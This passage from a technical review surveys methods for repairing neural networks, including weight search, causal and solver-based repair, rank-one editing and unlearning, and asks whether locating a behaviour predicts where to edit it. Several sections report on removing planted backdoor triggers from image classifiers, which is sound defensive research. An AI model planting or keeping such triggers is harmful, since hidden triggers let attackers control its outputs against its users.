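The researchers also targeted one kind of error in each of six networks. For CIFAR-10, the error was mistaking cats for dogs, and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it was mistaking shirts for T-shirts. They report rates, which give the following totals for the six test sets combined.

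| Method | Images of the target class corrected | Images broken, all classes | Broken per target image corrected | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 144 | 379 | 2.6 | −0.04 points |
| Arachne | 950 | 3,801 | 4.0 | −3.6 points |
| Retraining | 418 | 2,570 | 6.1 | +0.1 points |

NeuRecover broke only a tenth as many images as Arachne, mostly because it did less. It corrected about a seventh as many target images, so it broke somewhat fewer images per correction. Retraining broke many images but also corrected many outside the target class, so accuracy rose slightly. Retraining is the better choice if accuracy is all that matters, but Tokui and colleagues have in mind a user who must investigate every new failure of a safety-critical system, and 2,570 new errors would mean a great deal of work for that user. They had to write their own version of Arachne because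 its code was not public, so its poor results may partly reflect their settings.

### Causal effects and constraints

Other tools from the same period kept the two stages but replaced one of them. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, changed how to choose the weights. Their tool, CARE, calculates the average causal effect of every hidden neuron x on an outcome y, such as the network's tendency to favour one group:

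effect = average of y with x fixed at 1 − average of y with x fixed at 0

In the example network, the effects of a, b and c on f, averaged over the two inputs, are 1, 1 and −3. These effects come from ablation with two chosen replacement values. CARE selects the 10% of neurons with the largest effects, in any layer, and adjusts their weights using particle swarm optimization.

A gradient measures the causal effect of a very small intervention, so Sun and colleagues are too dismissive when they argue that gradients reveal only statistical correlation while their own measure is causal. CARE's advantage over gradients is that it measures the effect of a larger change, as any ablation does.

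CARE first checks whether the network breaks a stated rule. In one example, the rule lets a network that predicts income favour one sex by at most one percentage point. The gap is 1.3 points, so CARE repairs the network. Sun and colleagues improved fairness by an average of 62% across the networks they tested. They also cut the success rate of planted triggers from over 98% to below 1%, and reduced violations of safety rules to below 1%.

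*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) replaces the search with a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions. It adds an unknown change δ to each suspicious weight and writes the network's outputs as formulas in the δs. The solver then looks for small changes that give the target images the right class without changing the predictions for the reference images.

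In their worked example, a small network gives an input scores of 5.91 for class 0 and 5.62 for class 1, but class 1 is correct. One neuron feeding class 1 has an activation of about 3.3, so its weight must rise by a δ that satisfies

5.62 + 3.3δ > 5.91

Any δ above 0.09 is enough. Raising the weight from 1.5 to 1.6 increases the class-1 score to 5.95, and the other inputs keep their classes.

The same approach works inside the network if the solver has a condition to satisfy there. Usman and colleagues use activation patterns as that condition. In the same small network, the first neuron of the second layer is off and the other is on for inputs correctly classified as class 0. Both are on for a misclassified input. Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 switches the first neuron off and corrects the prediction.

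NNrepair solves for one class at a time to keep the conditions manageable, then combines the resulting networks. On small image classifiers, it raised accuracy by up to 45.6 percentage points on images with planted triggers and 10.4 points on images with adversarial noise. It raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points, which suggests that the method works better on errors with a common cause than on the scattered mistakes of a normal network.

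Unlike a swarm, a solver can guarantee the result on the images it receives. But the smallest sufficient change is fragile. For the example network, the conditions are 2 − w > 0 and w > 0, and the smallest change from w = 3 stops just below 2, where the network gets Input 1 right by only a tiny margin. Arachne's fitness formula gives w = 1 a higher score because a lower loss also raises the score.

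### Repairing unequal accuracy

*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) adapts Arachne to classifiers that treat two groups of people differently. It computes slope and forward impact separately for each group. A weight scores highly if it matters more to errors on the disadvantaged group than to errors on the other group. To protect correct predictions, FairFLRep subtracts a similar ratio computed on them. The swarm then minimises a measure of the gap between the groups, such as the difference in their false positive rates.

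The researchers repaired two networks that predict gender from faces, using four datasets and four measures of fairness, for a total of 32 comparisons. They ran each repair 30 times and counted a win only when the difference was statistically significant and not negligible.

| FairFLRep against | Fairness: wins, ties, losses | Accuracy: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 29, 0, 3 | 10, 3, 19 |
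| Arachne's choice of weights, with the fairness search | 7, 23, 2 | 4, 26, 2 |

FairFLRep was nearly always fairer than Arachne, but it usually lost some accuracy. In the second comparison, where both methods used the fairness search, the new way of choosing weights made no clear difference in 23 of 32 cases. Openja and colleagues conclude that fairness matters in both stages, but their results, like those for NeuRecover, suggest that most of the gain comes from the search's objective.

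The new objective also made repair faster. Repairing VGG16 on one dataset took 7 minutes with FairFLRep and 41 minutes with Arachne, because FairFLRep's search typically finished within 12 rounds, while Arachne's often needed 50 or more.

FairFLRep normally edits the last layer. When Openja and colleagues edited a deeper layer instead, the results depended on the network and the data. For LeNet-5, a small network, editing the last layer worked as well or better. For VGG16, editing a deeper layer made the model slightly fairer on some measures for two datasets. There may be no layer that is always best to edit.

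### Rank-one editing

Another kind of repair changes a whole layer, but in only one direction. The investigator treats the layer's weight matrix W as a memory that maps "keys" to "values". A key k is the list of activations entering the layer at one position, and its value v = Wk is the list leaving it. To repair an error, the investigator assigns a better value v* to the key k* that leads to it, while changing the values of other keys as little as possible.

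The edited matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The columns of K are keys from many inputs, so C records which activations are common and which tend to occur together. If the layer has no nonlinear step, the edit gives k* exactly the value v* when

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The change is "rank-one" because every row is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k). The term in parentheses measures the overlap between k and k*, so the output stays the same when that term is zero.

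The last step of the example network is such a layer. Its weights are 2 and −3, and its key is the pair (min(1, a + b), c), which is (1, 1) for Input 1 and (0, 1) for Input 2. With both keys in K, C⁻¹k* is (1, 0). The edit therefore changes only the weight on min(1, a + b), which differs between the inputs, and leaves the weight on c unchanged because c is active on both.

| | Weight on min(1, a + b) | Weight on c | f on Input 1 | f on Input 2 |
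|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Halving c's weight | 2 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Rank-one edit without C | 2.75 | −2.25 | +0.5 | −2.25 |
| Rank-one edit with C | 3.5 | −3 | +0.5 | −3 |

All three repairs give Input 1 the same margin, but only the edit with C leaves the result for Input 2 unchanged. But a real layer must handle far more keys than it has dimensions, so an edit will change its output for some of them.

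The best place to edit a network can differ from the component that caused its mistake. Component scores would point to c, the unit that causes the error on Input 1, but the least disruptive edit does not modify c.

### Repairs from a single clean image

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses rank-one editing to stop image classifiers from relying on misleading cues. Researchers developed the technique in 2020 to change what image generators produce, and in 2021 used it to teach classifiers new associations, for example that a vehicle with wooden wheels can still be a car.

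Yang and colleagues start from a pair of images, a corrupted one that contains the cue and a clean one that doesn't. They take the keys from the corrupted image and the values from the clean one, so the edit makes the layer respond to the corrupted image as if the cue were absent. Because an image supplies a key at every position, they fit Λ in small gradient steps instead of using the formula above. They argue that removing the cue's effect is easier than teaching the network something new, because the network has already learned the right response to the clean image and the cue appeared in its training data. The cue's keys can therefore be included in C.

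Their method estimates which layer is best to edit, edits it, and repeats until the model gives the two images nearly the same output or overall accuracy has fallen by a set amount. For comparison, they also tried editing only the last convolutional layer, which is the usual choice.

The first test used networks with a planted trigger, a faint logo that made them assign an image to the class the attacker chose. The table gives the networks' accuracy on ordinary images and how often the attack succeeded on images with the logo.

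| Repair | Clean images used | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.7% | 99.9% | 69.1% | 87.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.8% | 73.1% | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.6% | 13.2% | 68.4% | 21.9% |
| Rank-one, last layer | 1 | 92.9% | 2.6% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Rank-one, chosen layers | 1 | 93.7% | 1.3% | 66.8% | 1.6% |
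| Rank-one, chosen layers | 20 | 93.6% | 0.3% | 68.8% | 0.1% |

One clean image was enough to make the trigger almost completely ineffective, and 20 images did so with very little loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning is a weak baseline here because Yang and colleagues retrained only the last convolutional layer.

Most of the benefit comes from rank-one editing itself. With one image, choosing the layers lowered attack success by a further 1.2 to 1.4 points, but it also lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 1.1 points. The choice mattered more with a different logo: attack success on ImageNet was 15.2% after editing the last layer and 6.2% after editing chosen layers. Yang and colleagues give no result for the last layer with 20 images. Their method can also edit several layers in turn, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from picking the right layer.

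The repair carried over to other versions of the trigger. One network responded to the logo in five positions. An edit based on one image with the logo at the bottom right cut the attack's success rate for that position from 99.7% to 6.4%. For the three other positions with reported results, the rate fell to between 9.0% and 9.5%.

The next test involved irrelevant cues that a network had used to reach correct answers. For example, many photographs of benign skin lesions contained coloured patches, so the network learned to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. A network that ignores the cue should be equally accurate with and without it. The table gives the difference in accuracy in percentage points.

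| Repair | CIFAR-10, added logo | ImageNet, added logo | Skin lesions, coloured patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 10.4 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning, 20 clean images | 10.7 | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| Rank-one, last layer | 2.2 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Rank-one, chosen layers | 1.9 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The rank-one edits used one clean image for each logo and ten for the patches. Editing chosen layers with 20 clean images reduced the gaps for the logos to 0.1 and 2.1 points. The result on skin lesions is the most useful because nobody added those patches to test the method. Accuracy on lesions without patches stayed at about 61%, so the repair removed the network's reliance on patches without making it better at diagnosis.

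On Waterbirds, which involves recognizing birds against unusual backgrounds, editing chosen layers raised accuracy for the worst group from 62.9% to 69.2%, while editing the last layer raised it to 66.8%. Shah and colleagues had earlier gained 19 points by switching off filters. The two studies used different networks and set-ups, but the larger gain is a reason to try simple ablation first on this kind of problem.

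The third problem was feature leakage, in which a network draws on a part of the image that contains no information. Yang and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits with a meaningless block above or below them. Using one clean image, they reduced the leakage score from 3.60 to 2.66 by editing the last layer, and to 2.42, about two thirds of the original score, by choosing which layers to edit.

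All of these repairs need a clean version of a corrupted image. For the skin lesions, the researchers made one by hand, covering each patch with skin copied from elsewhere in the photograph. For a dog that a network calls a chicken, making one might mean replacing a farmyard background. Either way, someone has to know what misled the network before they can remove it.

### How well the layer score works

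To decide where to edit, Yang and colleagues calculate a score for each layer from integrated gradients, with the corrupted image as the baseline. For unit i in a layer, with activation yᵢ,

Mᵢ = (yᵢ on the clean image − yᵢ on the corrupted image) × average slope of f with respect to yᵢ

where the average runs over images between the two. They multiply the list of M values by the edit direction C⁻¹k*, and choose the layer where the result is largest.

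They checked the score on 12 networks by editing each layer separately and ranking the results. The layer the score ranked first was the best one to edit in nine networks, and the best layer was always among its top five. Each network had 8 to 16 layers, so a random choice would find the best one in about one network of the 12. This is good evidence for the score, although the sample is small and most of the networks had planted logos. The result is also notable because researchers disagree about whether localisation predicts edit success in language models.

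The mathematical argument for the score is weaker. Yang and colleagues state as a lemma that in every layer the M values add up to the same total, the difference between the network's outputs on the two images. They say that this puts layers "on equal footing". But the lemma is false in general. By the chain rule, the difference between the outputs is

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂yᵢ) × (dyᵢ/dα) dα

where α runs from 0 at the corrupted image to 1 at the clean one. This is the layer's total conductance, not the total of the M values. The two totals agree if every activation changes at a constant rate, if the slopes are constant, or if the errors happen to cancel.

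The example network gives a counterexample. Suppose all three units start at 0 and end at 1, so f goes from 0 to −1. Unit c rises steadily, but a and b rise together in the first half of the path and then stay at 1. Their sum reaches the cap of 1 after a quarter of the path, so the slope of f with respect to each of them is 2 for that quarter and 0 afterwards, an average of 0.5. The M values are 0.5, 0.5 and −3, which add up to −2. Conductance gives 1, 1 and −3, which add up to the correct −1.

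The proof in the appendix starts from the correct definition of Mᵢ, but its last step wrongly replaces the sum with an integral of ∂f/∂yᵢ over the input. This omits the rate at which yᵢ changes with the input, a factor that the fundamental theorem of calculus requires. Yang and colleagues add a further error in the experiments by estimating the average slope from only two points. In the counterexample, the slopes for a and b are zero at the midpoint and the end, so using those two points would give a total of −3.

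Using conductance would correct the lemma, but equal totals would still not make the scores comparable, because the score measures the Euclidean norm of the M values, not their sum. For example, a layer with values of 5 and −4 and a layer with values of 0.5 and 0.5 both sum to 1, but their norms are about 6.4 and 0.7.

The score also depends on how a layer's inputs and weights are scaled. Multiplying the activations that enter a layer by ten and dividing its weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it makes C⁻¹k*, and so the score, ten times smaller. Someone using the method on a new kind of network should therefore also edit a few other layers and compare the results, as Yang and colleagues did in their check.

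## Checking a repair and whether location predicted its success

Yang and colleagues edited each layer in turn and found that the best layer to edit varied between networks. They could usually identify it using their score. Whether to keep a repair is a separate decision that depends on how well the repair works on new inputs, what it breaks, and whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

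### Five checks

Suppose an investigator has edited the imaginary ResNet-50 that misclassifies some photographs of dogs as chickens, using 20 of those photographs as the target set and 50 others as the reference set.

1. Test new photographs with the same error. To find them, run the original network on fresh photographs of dogs and keep every one it calls a chicken. A repair that corrects 19 of the original 20 but only 6 of 20 new ones has fitted those particular photographs.
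2. Compare the two networks' predictions on a large set of other photographs, one photograph at a time. A repair that breaks 300 predictions and corrects 300 others leaves accuracy unchanged.
3. Test inputs that resemble the targets but should keep their labels, such as real chickens. The repair has failed if the network now calls many of them dogs. Overall accuracy will barely show this, because chickens are a small part of the data.
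4. Test photographs from other sources, such as a different camera or season. The repair may stop working there or do more damage. If the aim was to remove knowledge, also retrain the model briefly and see whether the knowledge returns.
5. Repeat the repair at random locations, changing the same number of weights with the same data and tuning. Then fine-tune the whole network on that data. If the random edits do as well, the repair may still be useful, but choosing the location added nothing. If fine-tuning does better on the first four checks, use fine-tuning.

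A repair can pass the first check by destroying the behaviour that the second check tests for. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) trained small language models to stop asking needless questions. One edited model, Gemma 2 2B, stopped asking questions altogether, even on 100 ambiguous requests.

Damage to similar inputs is easy to miss. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) made image classifiers forget chosen training examples and compared these classifiers with networks retrained without those examples. After they deleted the digit 9, accuracy fell most on the digits whose activations were closest to those of 9. For one deleted example in linear regression, they prove that the main part of the extra loss on another example is proportional to the square of the dot product of the two examples' feature vectors. If all the feature vectors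 have length 1, this part is nine times as large when the dot product is 0.9 as when it is 0.3.

Dolgova and Stich also show, in a simplified setting, that further training on the retained examples can restore the network's performance on those examples without restoring it on new inputs close to the deleted ones. The third check therefore needs photographs that were not used in the repair.

### Counting corrections and new errors

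Suppose the repair corrects the predictions for 40 of 50 new target photographs. Among 50,000 other predictions, it corrects none and makes 0.2% wrong that were previously right. The repair fixes 40 errors but introduces 100, so the network makes 60 more errors overall.

The trade can still be worth making if the target errors are more harmful. With 100 new errors for 40 fixed, a target error must do at least 2.5 times as much harm as a typical new one. A clinic might accept 100 extra false alarms to catch 40 melanomas that its classifier had missed, because a missed melanoma does much more harm than a false alarm.

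Whether the repair reduces errors overall also depends on how common the target errors are. They make up about one in 1,000 photographs in this test, but they may be more common in use. If their share of all inputs is s, the repair corrects 0.8s and breaks 0.002(1 − s). These are equal when s is about 0.25%, or one input in 400. Misclassified dogs might be that common in photographs from a farmyard camera, but probably not in a general photo library.

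With only 50 target photographs, the 95% interval for the correction rate is about 67% to 89%. The corresponding range for the break-even share is 0.22% to 0.30%.

### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

The fifth check is whether the location mattered. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used 652 facts that the model already completed correctly, such as which country a university is in.

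To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of patching. They added noise to the subject of the sentence, which lowered the probability of the right answer, then restored the normal outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers for one word at a time. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this recovered.

For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5, because they would have recovered half of the lost probability. Each layer's effect is its largest recovery across all the words in the prompt.

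Next, they edited each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, to make the model give a false answer. They measured success by the rewrite score, where p is the probability of the new answer:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

The main editing method was ROME, which applies a rank-one edit to one MLP layer. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

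Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

Injecting a false fact might simply be the wrong kind of edit for tracing to predict, so they tried five.

| Edit | Aim for a prompt whose answer is "Spain" |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more likely |
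| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the noisy prompt more likely |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noisy |

Hase and colleagues tried each edit with four methods: ROME, a version of it called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five. Tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variance in edit success than the choice of layer did. The link was clearest when they used fine-tuning for fact forcing, a task that uses the same noisy input as tracing, but even there the gain was about 3%.

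ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for any localisation method to predict. That doesn't explain the results as a whole, because across all the combinations the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty of room for tracing to improve the prediction. The conclusion also held for a second dataset, for GPT2-XL, for localisation by zeroing, and for scores that measured paraphrases and effects on similar subjects. It may not hold for larger models, or for behaviour other than completing short factual sentences.

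Later comparisons gave mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that write by filling in masked words. Across layers, tracing effects correlated strongly with editing success in LLaDA (0.98) but much less in Dream (0.33). *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at layers with larger tracing effects. Both papers looked for layers that work well on average, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps once the layer is known. Tracing could therefore help in choosing a default layer without helping to find a better one for individual facts.

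### Where information is carried and where to change it

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. Suppose layer 5 raises the right answer's logit by 3 relative to a wrong answer's, layer 20 raises it by 1, and layer 12 adds nothing. Tracing would point to layer 5. But an edit that makes layer 12 subtract 5 on this question lowers the difference between the two logits from +4 to −1 and changes the answer.

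Layer 12 can do this if it receives activations that identify the question and if later layers don't cancel its output. Neither condition depends on what the layer contributed before the edit. Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so.

Side effects depend on how often other inputs trigger the edited part. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found that edits did the least damage on other inputs when made at units that activate rarely and sharply. Choosing units whose output translates into a recognisable word did not reduce the damage and, if anything, increased it.

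Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, separates the two questions mathematically. Take a base model, a fine-tuned version of it, and a set of components whose activations one can copy from the fine-tuned model into the base. For some adapter (a small trainable addition to frozen weights) near those components,

adapter's loss ≤ fine-tuned model's loss + L × (patching gap + training gap)

L limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. The patching gap is the distance between the patched model's outputs and the fine-tuned model's. The training gap is the distance between the adapter's outputs and the patched model's. Good localisation makes the patching gap small but gives no information about the training gap.

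Asiaee measured both kinds of success in Pythia-410M. Copying five of 408 components recovered 93% of the improvement from fine-tuning on general multiple-choice questions and 103% on biomedical ones. Asiaee then compared adapters with equal numbers of trainable parameters.

| Blocks with adapters | Loss, school maths | Loss, multiple choice | Loss, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
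| Random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| All | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

Choosing blocks by patching did worse than choosing them at random on maths, and its small advantages on the other tasks were within the variation between runs. The test is not quite fair to localisation, though, because Asiaee chose the blocks by the scores of their attention heads, while MLP blocks ranked among the most important components.

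Another obstacle is that the traced location may be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording.

### Edits at random locations

A random control can mislead if the edit is weak. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) located 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B by how well each head's output separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Adding vectors to random heads usually had little effect, and the difference was highly significant.

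The located heads' advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each location. Sixteen random heads then did as well as the 16 located ones, and both sets nearly matched training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Five of 24 heads tested one at a time also did as well, though none of the five separated true answers from false ones especially accurately. Wang and Veitch suggest that the earlier, weaker edit had favoured the located heads because its vectors and the choice of heads came from the same activations. The experiment covers one model and one behaviour, but it shows why a random control should get as much tuning as the repair.

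Unlearning, or removing chosen knowledge from a model, allows a stricter test because researchers can decide where to put the knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first compared three localisation methods with random choice. Each method picked 10% of the vectors that MLP neurons add to the running total. On a measure of forgetting against retention, random choice scored 0.529 in a Llama model and 0.582 in an OLMo model, while the best localisation method scored 0.525 and 0.542.

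Poor localisation could explain that result. To test this, the researchers trained facts about fictitious authors into a random 10% of the vectors, with everything else frozen. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or a different 10%. Changing the vectors that held the facts was never significantly better across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures (every p-value was above 0.3). Five runs per comparison could miss a small benefit, but the average scores for the trade-off between forgetting and retention differed by at most 0.007.

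### Where localisation helped

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that tracing is a poor guide, but they found another kind of localisation that worked. In their account, some MLP layers look up a fact about a subject, such as an athlete's sport, and later components turn it into an answer. Tracing tends to pick the later components, and changing those can stop one form of the answer while leaving the fact available for other forms.

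To find the layers that look up an athlete's sport, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to make the model associate each of 16 or 64 athletes with a wrong sport. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the controls included fine-tuning randomly chosen components with the same number of parameters as the selected layers.

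Guo and colleagues tested the edited models on multiple-choice questions, a format not used for the edit. Accuracy on the new answer was more than 40% higher after edits to the lookup layers than with any other localisation. They also retrained the models on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the lost knowledge after edits to the lookup layers and up to 63% after edits chosen by tracing. The advantage of editing the lookup layers was much smaller when they replaced one sport for all its athletes, and the retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks.

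*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) planted invented personal details in known weights of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. It then scored how well each unlearning method's changes picked out those weights, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A version given the locations of those weights scored 0.915, and its models leaked the fewest addresses after further training. For phone and licence numbers, the best existing method resisted leakage as well as the version given the locations.

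This doesn't show that the location caused the benefit, because the main comparison doesn't include an edit of the same size to randomly chosen weights, and the existing methods also used different training objectives.

Zavattari and colleagues compared a localised edit with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Their models often asked which draft to send when only one draft matched the request. In all five models, they found a layer where changing the activations along one direction turned 72% to 100% of held-out needless questions into actions. Random directions changed at most one question. They then trained adapters either around that layer or in every layer. To pass, a repair had to at least halve both the needless interventions and the cost of supervision, lose no more than ten of about 100 useful questions, and preserve general ability.

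| Model | Passes, located layers | Passes, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, both repairs removed most of the needless questions, but ordinary fine-tuning, which trains every layer, also removed 11 to 14 useful ones. In the other models, ordinary fine-tuning was safer. Zavattari and colleagues had set two rules in advance for predicting which method would work better, based on the layer's depth and the geometry of its activations, but both rules failed. They also didn't test an equally narrow edit in other layers, so the narrower repair may have done better in Qwen because it changed fewer layers, rather than because it changed the right ones.

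### Why the results differ

Choosing the right location helps most clearly when the test is whether an edit lasts. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit changed the answer, which edits at many locations can do. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer came back in another format or after retraining, which depends on whether the edit changed the fact itself or only one route to it. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, also argue for examining a model's parameters as well as its behaviour.

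What the localisation method is designed to find also matters. Tracing finds components with a large effect on the output, while Guo and colleagues looked for the stage that supplies the fact. They tested both with edits of the same size, so edit size can't explain the difference in results.

The conflict between the results of Lee and colleagues and those of Boglioni and colleagues is harder to resolve, because both groups planted the knowledge themselves. Lee and colleagues used the same training objective at the true and random locations but didn't retrain the models to see whether the facts returned. Boglioni and colleagues did retrain them, but changed the objective along with the location. An experiment with one objective, true and random locations of equal size, and a retraining test would show whether the conflict comes from the missing retraining test or the change in objective.

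There is less evidence from image networks. *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* (2024) found that image classifiers were about as accurate after changes to random parameters as after changes to top-ranked ones, although the results of random choice were less consistent. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested networks that mark cracks in photographs. On familiar kinds of image, training selected parameters worked better than training an equal number of random ones. On new datasets, this advantage remained for the network SegFormer but largely disappeared for SAM2.
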